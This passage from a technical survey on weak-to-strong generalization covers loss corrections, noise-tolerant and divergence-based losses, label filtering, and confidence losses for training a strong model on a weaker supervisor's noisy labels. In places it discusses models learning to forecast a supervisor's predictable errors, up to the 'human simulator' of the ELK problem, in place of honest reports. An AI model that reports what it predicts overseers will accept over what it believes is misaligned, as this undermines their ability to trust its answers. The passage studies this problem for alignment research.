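| Code with the odd line | 0.8 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 171 |

As e₀ + e₁ approaches 1, the number of labels needed grows without limit. At exactly 1, the labels carry no information about the truth, so no correction exists. Natarajan and colleagues' bound on how far the trained classifier can fall short includes a term proportional to 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

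Errors in the estimated rates are magnified in the same way. If the developer estimates e₁ as 0.75 instead of 0.8 for the code with the odd line, the corrected loss rewards a report of 0.6. At 0.85, the formula gives 1.8, so the best available report is 1. Liu and colleagues give every report a score of zero when the estimated rates sum to nearly 1. This avoids extreme scores but removes any reward for honesty on those questions.

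### Losses designed to tolerate noise

Other methods use a loss that noise affects less, so they don't need to estimate error rates. Absolute error is the simplest example. Its values for the two possible labels always add up to 1, so if the supervisor flips labels at random at a rate e, the expected loss changes from L to e + (1 − 2e)L. The best report stays the same as long as e is below one half. Zhang and Sabuncu credit Ghosh and colleagues with proving the general version of this result.

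Absolute error is hard to train with. In Zhang and Sabuncu's test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a network trained with it reached at most 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through correctly labelled data, while one trained with log loss reached 39.92% after seven. Log loss speeds up learning by giving extra weight to examples where the network put little probability on the label, but those are also the examples where the label is most likely to be wrong.

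Generalized cross-entropy is their compromise. If f is the probability that the model put on the supervisor's label, the loss is

(1 − fᵏ)/k,

where k is the setting that moves it from log loss (as k approaches 0) to absolute error (at k = 1). Compared with log loss, it multiplies each example's effect on the parameters by fᵏ. If the model puts a probability of 0.1 on the label and k is 0.5, the example has about a third of the effect it would have had. Zhang and Sabuncu also propose a truncated version that ignores an example altogether while f is below a threshold.

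Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) say in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* that existing versions of generalized cross-entropy tend to underfit complex datasets. They propose a version that is easier to optimize, and they report faster training and better calibration, especially with noisy labels.

The following table shows which report each loss rewards when the model's belief is 0.9:

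| Loss | Typical code (s = 0.64) | Code with the odd line (s = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score or log loss | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, k = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected for e₁ = 0.3, e₀ = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Corrected with the right rates for each | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the code with the odd line, the noise-tolerant losses move the report further from the belief. This may be why generalized cross-entropy did not improve results for Burns and colleagues. They also tried adding random noise to the labels, which made the supervisor harder to imitate, especially early in training, but did not improve final accuracy. They did not tune either method carefully, so these results are only weak evidence against the methods.

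Some later work on weak supervision reverses cross-entropy by swapping the report and the soft label in the formula. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found that the reversed loss consistently beat the standard one in experiments with GPT-2 models, when both included an extra term for confidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) compared them without that term. The reversed loss improved accuracy by 0.67 percentage points in one pairing of models and slightly reduced it in two others. A combination that uses the reversed loss only where the supervisor is unsure did best in all three pairings, beating cross-entropy by 0.15 to 0.9 points. One might expect gains this small from handling the supervisor's uncertainty better, so they give little reason to think that the student had stopped copying predictable errors.

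### Learning which labels to believe

If error rates vary by question, a developer can try to predict which labels are most likely to be wrong and discard them. The supervisor's confidence is an obvious guide. Burns and colleagues trained student models on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

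Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, look inside the supervisor instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A weak model answers questions whose correct answers the developer knows.
2. A small network learns to predict whether each answer is correct from the weak model's activations, taken from the last layer at the final word or symbol of the answer.
3. The weak model labels a new set of questions, and the small network gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
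4. The strong student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

The researchers compared this with training on the same number of weak labels chosen without regard to trust, and on the same number of true labels. Some of the accuracies were:

| Task | Supervisor and student | Before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
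| Multiple choice | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 13B | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 14B | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The researchers measure recovery as the share of the improvement from training on true labels that a method achieves. The baseline is the untrained student, whereas PGR uses the weak supervisor as its baseline, so the two percentages are not comparable. On multiple-choice questions, recovery ranged from 93% to 114% with trusted labels and from 12% to 91% with unfiltered labels. In maths, it ranged from 89% to 93% with trusted labels and from 73% to 85% with unfiltered labels. Chess results depended on the model family, and the larger OLMo2 students stayed well short of what true labels achieved.

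Filtering worked partly by favouring easier questions. In chess, the trusted puzzles were rated easier than average, and choosing random puzzles of the same difficulty gave small students some of the benefit but large students none. About 95% of the trusted labels matched the official solution. Replacing the other 5% with the official moves made the students slightly worse, and a chess engine often rated the supervisor's move above the official one.

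All of this takes a good deal of trusted data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the number of known answers used to train the small network on chess, then measured how well it separated right labels from wrong ones:

| Known answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 50,000 | 0.96 |

The known answers can come from a different dataset, but apparently not from a different kind of task. A network trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, scored 0.92 on other multiple-choice tests. One trained on chess scored 0.56 on them, close to guessing. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers also used true answers to decide how many labels to keep, though not which ones. For developers who cannot do that, they suggest setting a cutoff with a small trusted sample. In their example, this kept 16% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

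A trust score is in effect an estimate of the error rate for a single label, which the standard correction lacks. With enough known answers about code, the small network might learn to distrust "false" labels on code with the odd-looking line. If the developer then drops such code from training, the loss neither penalizes nor rewards an honest report on it, as when a reader declines to judge. (A related approach, which selects questions by what the student itself knows, raises the same issue.)

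The developer could instead use the score to change the label. With e₁ = 0.8, e₀ = 0.1 and a belief of 0.9, a "false" label on such code has only an 11% chance of being correct. The developer could replace it with a soft label of 0.89, and a "true" label with 0.95. These soft labels average 0.9, so a proper loss would then reward the model for reporting 0.9. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested only filtering.

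Their method also needs access to the supervisor's activations, which a developer does not have when the supervisor is a person. The researchers leave noisy human labels to future work. A version for human supervisors would have to predict their mistakes from the question and the label, and training it to do so would require correct answers to the kinds of questions that people get wrong.

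## When the model cannot fit the supervisor's errors

Correcting the loss requires information about where the supervisor makes mistakes. Yet models trained on uncorrected labels have often outperformed their supervisors, even though the loss rewards them for copying every predictable error. This is partly because training on many labels averages out random errors. A model may also fail to learn errors that are predictable in principle, either because it cannot distinguish the questions the supervisor gets wrong or because training stops before it learns to.

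### Results from ordinary fine-tuning

The best-known results date from 2023, when Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT-4 family on a smaller model's labels with ordinary cross-entropy. In nearly every pairing, the student became more accurate than its supervisor, but the size of the improvement depended on the task:

- On language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.
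- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.
- On predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

The students' pretraining text contained human-level work on such tasks, which might explain the improvement. Burns and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of a set of photographs. The student was a classifier built on the features of a newer model that had learned from images without labels. It was right on 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true labels, so the PGR was 41.5%. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen examples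 of the task done well.

The language model students still copied many mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 out of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the student agrees with it on 65 of those and on 15 of the 30 it gets wrong. The student agrees with the supervisor on 80 questions. It also answers 80 correctly, because it is right on the other 15 questions the supervisor gets wrong, but it has copied half of the supervisor's mistakes.

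Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Using true labels to choose when to stop would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 points on chatbot preferences, but a developer without true labels could not do this. Stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest lost about 10 of the 15 points on the language tasks.

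Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns. Burns and colleagues suggest that it is hard to train a pretrained model to fit a smaller model's errors, at least with limited fine-tuning data. They note that earlier researchers had found it surprisingly hard to train one model to match another's predictions, even when the model being trained was large enough to do so.

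If failing to fit the errors helps, a developer might try to restrict the student deliberately. Burns and colleagues tried stronger penalties on large parameters, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and limiting fine-tuning to a small family of parameter changes. None of these helped significantly. Burns and colleagues point out that their students were already bad at imitating their supervisors, so restrictions might matter more for a student that was good at it.

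### Why a poor fit can improve accuracy

Consider two pieces of code, one plain and one with the odd-looking line. The model's belief that the code works is 0.9 for each. The supervisor gives soft labels of 0.9 for the plain code and 0.2 for the other. Suppose that the student cannot make use of the odd line, so it must give both pieces the same report r. Its average squared loss against the labels is

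½[(r − 0.9)² + (r − 0.2)²] = (r − 0.55)² + 0.1225,

which is lowest at r = 0.55.

| | Plain code | Code with the odd line | Squared error against 0.9 | Misfit with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0 |
| Student that must answer both alike | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 |
| Student that can tell them apart | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0 |

The restricted student's error is 0.1225 lower than the supervisor's, and this difference exactly equals the student's misfit to the supervisor's labels. A student that can tell the two pieces apart fits the labels perfectly, so its error is the same as the supervisor's.

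The restricted student does not report its belief either. It is more accurate than the supervisor on the code with the odd line and less accurate on the plain code, because the loss still trains it to match the labels as closely as it can. The student corrects the supervisor much better when the errors are rare. If only one piece of code in ten has the odd line, the best common report is 0.83, and the average squared error is 0.049 for the supervisor and 0.0049 for the student. The difference is again the misfit, 0.0441.

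Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the general result for squared loss:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. In the example, each pair of reports is a point on a plane. The supervisor is at (0.9, 0.2), the target is at (0.9, 0.9), and the student can reach only points on the diagonal, where both reports are equal. Training moves the student to the point on the diagonal nearest the supervisor, (0.55, 0.55). The line from there to the supervisor meets the diagonal at a right angle, so the squared distance from supervisor to target equals the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to target. If the student's range of possible reports has a boundary, the angle can be wider than a right angle and the gain can exceed the misfit. For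 example, a student that must give both pieces the same report and can report only 0.7 or more would choose 0.7, with a gain of 0.205 and a misfit of 0.145.

The theorem requires two conditions. One is **convexity**, which means that if the student can produce two sets of answers, it can also produce any weighted average of them. Suppose this condition fails because the student can report only 0.3 on both pieces or 0.9 on both. The misfit is 0.185 for 0.3 and 0.245 for 0.9, so training selects 0.3. The student's error against 0.9 is then 0.36, which is larger than the supervisor's error of 0.245.

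**Realizability** means that the student can produce the right answers. If the supervisor is correct, and the code with the odd line really has only a 0.2 chance of working, a student that must answer both pieces alike cannot do so. It still reports 0.55, with a misfit of 0.1225, but the supervisor's error is now zero and the student's is 0.1225. The student is therefore worse than the supervisor by the same amount that it was better before, even though the labels, the loss and the trained student are the same in both cases. Misfit is a sign of improvement only if there is some other reason to think the student's limitations rule out more of the supervisor's errors than of its knowledge.

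Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that can only approximate the right answers and sees finitely many labels. The inequality then holds up to error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows. Convexity holds if developers adjust only a final linear layer and train with squared loss, but Burns and colleagues adjusted all of their language models' parameters. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* removes both conditions but adds a term to the bound. When the student's options are convex, that term can only help.

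Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the result from squared error to every Bregman divergence, the excess loss of a proper scoring rule. This covers classification, but with the reversed divergence, KL(q‖t), which puts the student's report q first. An ordinary final layer for classification turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, and the set of functions it can represent isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

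Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model supervising three larger ones and k = 100. Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. If the theorem's conditions hold, the misfit can exceed the gain only by the small error term. They attributed the discrepancy largely to a failure of realizability, because even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they measured error against the answers of the best student trained on true labels, rather than the truth, gain and misfit matched much better. Those answers roughly approximate what the student can work out about each question, so the theorem describes movement towards the student's own best judgement more accurately than movement towards the truth.

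### Forward KL, reverse KL and other divergences

If a student cannot fit every label, the choice of loss affects how it compromises between them. Ordinary cross-entropy is equivalent to the forward divergence, KL(t‖q), where t is the supervisor's soft label and q is the report. Both it and the reverse divergence belong to a family called f-divergences. An f-divergence takes the ratio between two probability distributions, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result:

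D(P‖Q) = Σ Q(y) · f(P(y)/Q(y)), summed over the possible answers y.

Every divergence in the table below is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. A student that can fit any pattern therefore does best to report the supervisor's soft label on every question, whichever of these divergences the developer chooses. If the supervisor always gives the same soft label to a question, that label is s. (With hard labels the reverse divergence is unusable as it stands, because it is infinite for any report other than complete certainty in the label.)

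The losses differ when a student must answer both pieces of code alike. The second column uses the same labels as before, and the third makes the supervisor more confident in its mistake:

| Loss | Report for labels 0.9 and 0.2 | Report for labels 0.9 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Jeffreys divergence (forward plus reverse KL) | 0.58 | 0.44 |
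| Reverse KL | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Forward KL averages the supervisor's probabilities, while reverse KL averages their log odds, which gives more influence to labels near 0 or 1. Reverse KL therefore moves the report towards the belief of 0.9 if the supervisor is less confident when it is wrong, and away from it if the supervisor is more confident. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* recommends reverse KL for much the same reason, that confident labels are more likely to be right, but warns that it may amplify extreme noise.

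Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's report q, so it also rewards certainty. For a label t, the loss is −q ln t − (1 − q) ln(1 − t), which is linear in q. If the soft label is 0.2, the best report is 0, so an unrestricted student rounds the label instead of matching it.

The reversed losses have generally done better in experiments, though only small models were tested. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* trained GPT-2 models to predict which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples for each. Reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. In 2 of the 12, however, students trained with the reversed losses were less accurate than their supervisors.

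In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared six divergences on similar tasks. With the supervisor's original labels, reverse KL and Jeffreys divergence were the most likely to beat cross-entropy. They then corrupted 10% to 40% of the labels by replacing a soft label t with 1 − t. Cross-entropy became much less accurate, while squared Hellinger distance performed best, sometimes beating the next-best loss by up to 3 percentage points.

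They also tried corrupting half of the labels, which removes all information about the original labels because each soft label and its opposite are then equally likely. Accuracy still ranged from 26% to 60%, depending on the dataset, the models and the loss. Differences between losses in that test cannot come from better use of the labels, which is a reason for caution about small differences elsewhere in the experiment. The corruption was random, so the results do not show how these losses handle an error that the student can predict.

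### Errors the student can learn

If students outperform their supervisors because they cannot fit the supervisors' errors, making those errors easier to fit should remove the advantage. Burns and colleagues tested this in three ways.

In their experiment with linear classifiers, the student improved on its supervisor much less when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors than when the errors were random. Even the student that could copy its supervisor perfectly did not always agree with it. The researchers attribute this to limited training data and a light penalty on large weights.

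In the comparison of label sets with equal error rates, a student trained on labels from a real weak model was often more accurate than its labels for part of training, then learned their errors. When the errors were on the longest prompts, the student began learning them much sooner. Prompt length is easy for a model to detect, so the student can soon distinguish the mislabelled questions from the rest.

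The same thing happens in the two-piece example if training separates the pieces gradually. Suppose that the student's reports start at 0.55 for both and that training slowly increases the difference d between them. The average squared error against 0.9 is then

0.1225 + d²/4,

which rises from 0.1225 to the supervisor's 0.245 as d goes from 0 to 0.7. Meanwhile the loss on the labels falls steadily to zero. A developer who watches only that loss sees continual improvement.

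In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak model's verdict into each prompt, and the average PGR fell to 0.002. With an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, PGR was around 0.8 on the original tasks but 0.046 ± 0.108 in this test. A few tasks kept a noticeable improvement.

This is strong evidence that the students' advantage depended on how hard the errors were to predict, since the questions, labels and models were otherwise the same. It is less clear how closely the experiment resembles training a future model with a human supervisor. The added sentence revealed the supervisor's answer on every question, whereas a real model would have to predict the answer and would sometimes be wrong. The sentence also put a request for the student's opinion right after another opinion, which might have encouraged agreement for reasons unrelated to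 the loss.

### More labels and more capable students

An ideal student that can represent the supervisor's errors will copy them once it has seen enough labels, so its advantage over the supervisor should eventually disappear. Yao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for f-divergences, showing that the difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most proportional to the square root of the misfit. With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, the misfit is zero, so the student is only as good as its supervisor.

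But a student may need to be much more capable than its supervisor to imitate it. Suppose a weak model gives a probability of one half to a coin always landing heads and one half to it always landing tails. If a developer samples the model's prediction for each toss separately, the labels will look like tosses of a fair coin. A student that has both of the weak model's hypotheses might still lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, in which case it could not reproduce the labels. Similarly, a computer needs far more processing power than an old games console to emulate it faithfully.

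This may help explain why larger students copied fewer errors in the 2023 experiments. If the argument is right, the trend should reverse once students become good enough at modelling their supervisors. It might reverse earlier if pretraining data contain a lot of text written by the weaker model, because the student would already have learned what that model's mistakes look like.

The effect of adding labels also depends on the student. In earlier theories, according to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student had some structural advantage: greater capacity, stronger regularization, or stopping before it had absorbed the supervisor's errors. The paper finds two regimes. In one, the student improves on its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a limited range. In the other, more labels help if the student network is wide enough.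 So adding weak labels does not always make the student imitate its supervisor's errors more, even if it would reproduce those errors given unlimited labels.

One proposal for avoiding that limit is to treat the labels as virtual evidence, a Bayesian device for evidence that may be mistaken. Virtual evidence multiplies a statement's odds by some factor, such as two, whereas ordinary updating rules out everything inconsistent with the statement. Many small updates in the same direction still add up, so this change would only slow imitation down. The proposal therefore also limits the labels' total influence.

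For example, a developer could make each label count 1% less than the one before. An unlimited number of labels would then have the combined influence of 100 labels at full weight. In the earlier calculation, each question about code with the odd line shifted an ideal learner's log odds towards label forecasting by 1.36 nats. If every label were about such code, the total shift would approach 136 nats, or about 197 bits. A learner that began by favouring honest answers by 1,000 bits would still favour them after any number of labels.

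The limit applies equally to correct labels, so a student that needs more than 100 labels' worth of evidence to learn the task will not learn it properly. The method also does not help if the learner is biased towards forecasting labels from the start, as in Christiano's example where predicting human answers took 9,000 fewer bits than translating. Virtual evidence is still only a sketch, and nobody has worked out exactly how to measure a label's influence on a neural network. There is also no particular reason to expect the method to produce good answers on questions unlike those in pretraining.

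Another approach uses the labels only to choose among things the student can already do. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes a strong model as a mixture of several ways of answering, called latent concepts. Aligning the model means changing how often it uses each one. The weak supervisor shows which concept the developer wants but applies it imperfectly.

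In this setting, they prove that training on the weak labels is inconsistent, meaning that some error remains even with unlimited data. The same is true of label refinement, in which the strong model sees weak labels as examples and writes improved ones. It still gives some weight to the wrong concepts. They then construct a procedure that does converge on the right answers:

1. Work out the separate concepts in the strong model's own outputs.
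2. Work out the concepts in the weak supervisor's outputs and how often it uses each.
3. Match each weak concept to the most similar strong one.
4. Answer with the strong model's version of each concept, in the proportions that the weak supervisor used.

If the matching is correct, the supervisor's mistakes in carrying out a concept don't affect the final answers. In a small experiment, researchers tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona using text from four weaker models. Fine-tuning on the weak text made the model less accurate, while refinement preserved its accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. A version of the new procedure clustered the strong model's outputs and fine-tuned it on the cluster closest to the weak text, which transferred the persona without reducing accuracy.

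Somerstep and colleagues describe the procedure as idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. It also requires each weak concept to be closer to its proper counterpart than to any other. If one of the strong model's ways of answering is "say what a hasty reader would say", a hasty reader's labels will match that one best. The procedure would then select the human simulator from the ELK problem, and more reliably than ordinary fine-tuning might.

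### Choosing a supervisor by the errors it passes on

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. For example, a second supervisor might give both pieces of code a soft label of 0.405. Its average squared error against 0.9 would be 0.245, the same as the hasty reader's. But a student that must give both pieces the same answer can fit these labels perfectly, so it would report 0.405, which rounds to "false", whereas the hasty reader's student reports 0.55, which rounds to "true".

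Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze this case for squared loss and students that learn linearly from their labels, such as a final linear layer on fixed features. In the simplest case, they divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, which the student inherits in full, and a part that it cannot represent, which it filters out. The student's error is then the inherited part plus the error it would have had with true labels. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

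This affects how a developer should combine several supervisors. The usual approach gives more weight to supervisors with smaller errors and accounts for errors they share. Li and Cai show that the resulting student can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible student, measured by how far each falls short of a student trained on true labels. The usual approach may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

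A developer cannot tell from unlabelled questions which supervisors these are, even with an unlimited supply of questions and as many trained students as they like. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds that have the same questions, the same two supervisors and the same trained students, and differ only in the truth. Training on the first supervisor's labels increases squared error by 1 in the first world and reduces it by 3 in the second. The best mixture gives that supervisor a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second. This is the same problem as in the two pieces of code, where a misfit of 0.1225 could be a gain or a loss.

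A small number of true labels can be enough to choose the weights, even if it is too small to train the student. With n true labels, the expected extra loss from choosing the weights imperfectly is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is at most one less than the number of supervisors. With ten supervisors, d is at most nine, however many features the student has.

Li and Cai tested their theory only on artificial data. In one constructed set of supervisors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. They have not measured how large the difference is for real supervisors, and they leave open the case of proper losses other than squared error. Their results also do not cover fine-tuning a whole network, where training can change which errors the student can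 represent.

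## Losses that reinforce the model's own prediction

A student trained only on its supervisor's labels will eventually copy the supervisor's errors if it can learn them. Burns and colleagues therefore added the student's own answers to the training target. Their auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for being confident in its current prediction, even when the supervisor's label differs.

Write CE(q, t) for the cross-entropy of a report q against a soft label t. The loss is

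(1 − a) · CE(q, t) + a · CE(q, h),

where h is the student's own report rounded to 1 or 0, and a is the weight on it. This is the same as ordinary cross-entropy against a mixture of the two targets,

(1 − a) · t + a · h.

The weight starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding varies between batches of questions so that exactly half of the reports in each batch lie above it.

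### Two stable reports

In the example of the code with the odd-looking line, the label forecast s is 0.2. Suppose the cutoff is fixed at 0.5. Training treats h as a constant (no gradient passes through it), so it moves the report towards the current mixture. That mixture is 0.2(1 − a) + a when the report is above 0.5, where h is 1, and 0.2(1 − a) when the report is below 0.5, where h is 0.

| Weight a | Stable report above 0.5 | Stable report below 0.5 |
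|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | none | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

Disagreement with the supervisor is stable only if the first mixture is itself above 0.5, which requires

a > (0.5 − s)/(1 − s).

In this example, the weight must exceed 0.375. This threshold is highest, at 0.5, when the supervisor always labels such statements false. At a weight of 0.75, the labels on a question cannot overturn the model's existing answer. Only training on other questions might still do so, because it adjusts the same parameters.

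Yet disagreement has the higher loss, at 0.50 for a report of 0.80 compared with 0.20 for a report of 0.05. With a fixed cutoff, h depends only on q, so this is still a pointwise loss, and the report that minimises it still depends only on s. The model's belief matters because training starts from it and proceeds in small steps. A report that starts at 0.9 settles at 0.80 and never reaches the lower minimum at 0.05.

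A report that starts at 0.55 also ends at 0.80. The loss preserves whether the report started above or below one half, but not the starting probability. At full weight, the final report is either 0.75 + 0.25s or 0.25s, so two statements that the model considers true get different reports only if their label forecasts differ. The difference in reports therefore reflects the supervisor's confidence rather than the model's.

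This result requires rounding. If h were the unrounded report, the mixture would equal the report only at 0.2, so the extra term would slow imitation without preventing it.

### Warm-up and the moving cutoff

While the weight is below 0.375, the target for the odd-looking code is below 0.5 whatever the model predicts. With a final weight of 0.75, this phase lasts for the first 10% of training, during which the model's prediction may move to the supervisor's side of 0.5.

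Suppose the report moves a tenth of the way to its current target during each 1% of training. A model that starts at 0.9 falls to about 0.54, then climbs back towards 0.80 as the weight grows. A model that starts at 0.55 falls below 0.5 within the first 2% of training and ends at 0.05. If the report moves a fifth of the way each time, even the model that starts at 0.9 falls below 0.5 within the first 5% of training. So with warm-up, a firm disagreement is more likely to survive than a weak one, but how firm it must be depends on how fast the model learns.

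Starting at full weight would avoid this, but would probably cause a worse problem. Burns and colleagues replaced the last layer of each language model with a new one that had two outputs, and the model first had to learn from the labels what those outputs meant. Its earliest reports may therefore have had little to do with what it believed.

With a fixed cutoff, a model that leaned towards "true" on every question would reinforce "true" on all of them. The moving cutoff also guards against this by requiring half of each batch to fall on each side, which uses the knowledge that about half of the statements are true. However, the target for one question then depends on the others. In a batch of four with reports of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the extra term pushes the last two towards "false", although the model considers both statements likely to be true. Burns and colleagues found that this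 balancing made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few. They consider it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

### Results with the confidence loss

In the 2023 experiments, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also made students agree with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, a student's answers were correct more often than they matched its supervisor's labels.

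The loss also reduced the decline in accuracy late in training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, using true labels to decide when to stop training added only about 5 percentage points of PGR with this loss, compared with about 15 without it.

Smaller students did slightly worse with the extra term than without it. The term also helped little or did harm in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels. It did not restore the performance of students that saw the supervisor's verdict in the prompt. The weak results for small students fit the derivation, because the loss reinforces the answers a student already has, and small students had worse answers. When Burns and colleagues tested models on seven of the tasks using only a prompt, most did poorly and only the largest did well.

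Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, tested a similar loss with five small supervisors and students of about 7 billion parameters. One task was to judge answers to science questions. The other was slot filling, in which the model writes out details from a request to a home assistant, such as the name of a restaurant. The PGRs were:

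| Supervisor | Science, without confidence term | Science, with it | Slot filling, without | Slot filling, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 50% | 61% | 30% | 15% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 71% | −7% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42% | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 56% | 68% | 40% | 34% |
| TinyLlama | 60% | 64% | 0% | −25% |

The term improved results with every supervisor on the science questions but worsened them with four of the five on slot filling. The slot-filling results are weak evidence of harm, because they varied a lot between runs and each figure averages only three runs. But they also provide no evidence that the gains on true-or-false questions carry over to writing text. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* found a modest improvement on harmlessness judgements with its GPT-2 models.

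### Entropy, products and self-training

The confidence loss is closely related to conditional entropy minimization, an established method for learning when only some examples have labels. It adds the entropy of the model's own report,

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

to the loss, which rewards reports near 0 or 1. With a weight of 0.75 on the entropy and 0.25 on the labels, the odd-looking code again has two stable reports, at about 0.86 and 0.015. But the dividing line between them is now about 0.67, because the entropy is nearly flat around one half and gives a hesitant model little to resist the labels with. A model that starts at 0.9 keeps its answer, while one that starts at 0.55 loses it even without warm-up.

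Burns and colleagues tried an entropy term and a similar one based on the squared distance from one half. Both helped in early tests with linear classifiers, but generally did worse than the confidence loss when the researchers fine-tuned whole models. They did badly when one answer was much more common than the other, or without the balancing step.

Another variant multiplies the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to each answer, then rescales them to add up to 1. For a report of 0.9 and a soft label of 0.2, the odds are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the target is 0.69. The target starts close to the model's own view, but with this soft label it is always lower than the current report, so the report falls to zero with enough training. No disagreement with the supervisor is stable under this loss. The loss consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on two language tasks, perhaps because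 training stopped before the disagreements disappeared, but it did poorly compared with the confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product did not improve performance. With the geometric mean, the only stable report is the soft label itself, as with ordinary cross-entropy.

Self-training uses the model's predictions as labels for further training. The confidence loss does this partially, mixing the model's predictions with the given labels throughout training. Researchers also call such mixtures bootstrapping, but Burns and colleagues use that word for a chain of models. In their chess experiment, a small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate models before the largest. This raised PGR, especially for large students. The same method gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on predicting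 which chatbot replies people prefer. Chess had more to gain from small steps because ordinary fine-tuning had worked well there only when the supervisor and student were close in size.

They also had students rephrase each question and rewarded them for giving the same answer to both versions, but saw no improvement on the datasets they tried. A student that copies its supervisor can be just as consistent as an honest one.

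### Using the model's labels only where it knows the answer

The confidence loss gives a model's guesses the same weight as its knowledge. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, try to separate the two:

1. The strong model answers questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers. It then learns to predict which of them it got right. The researchers call the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know".
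2. On the new task, the model's own answer becomes the label wherever P(IK) is above 0.8.
3. The other questions keep the supervisor's labels, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
4. The model trains on the combined set, while continuing to practise step 1.

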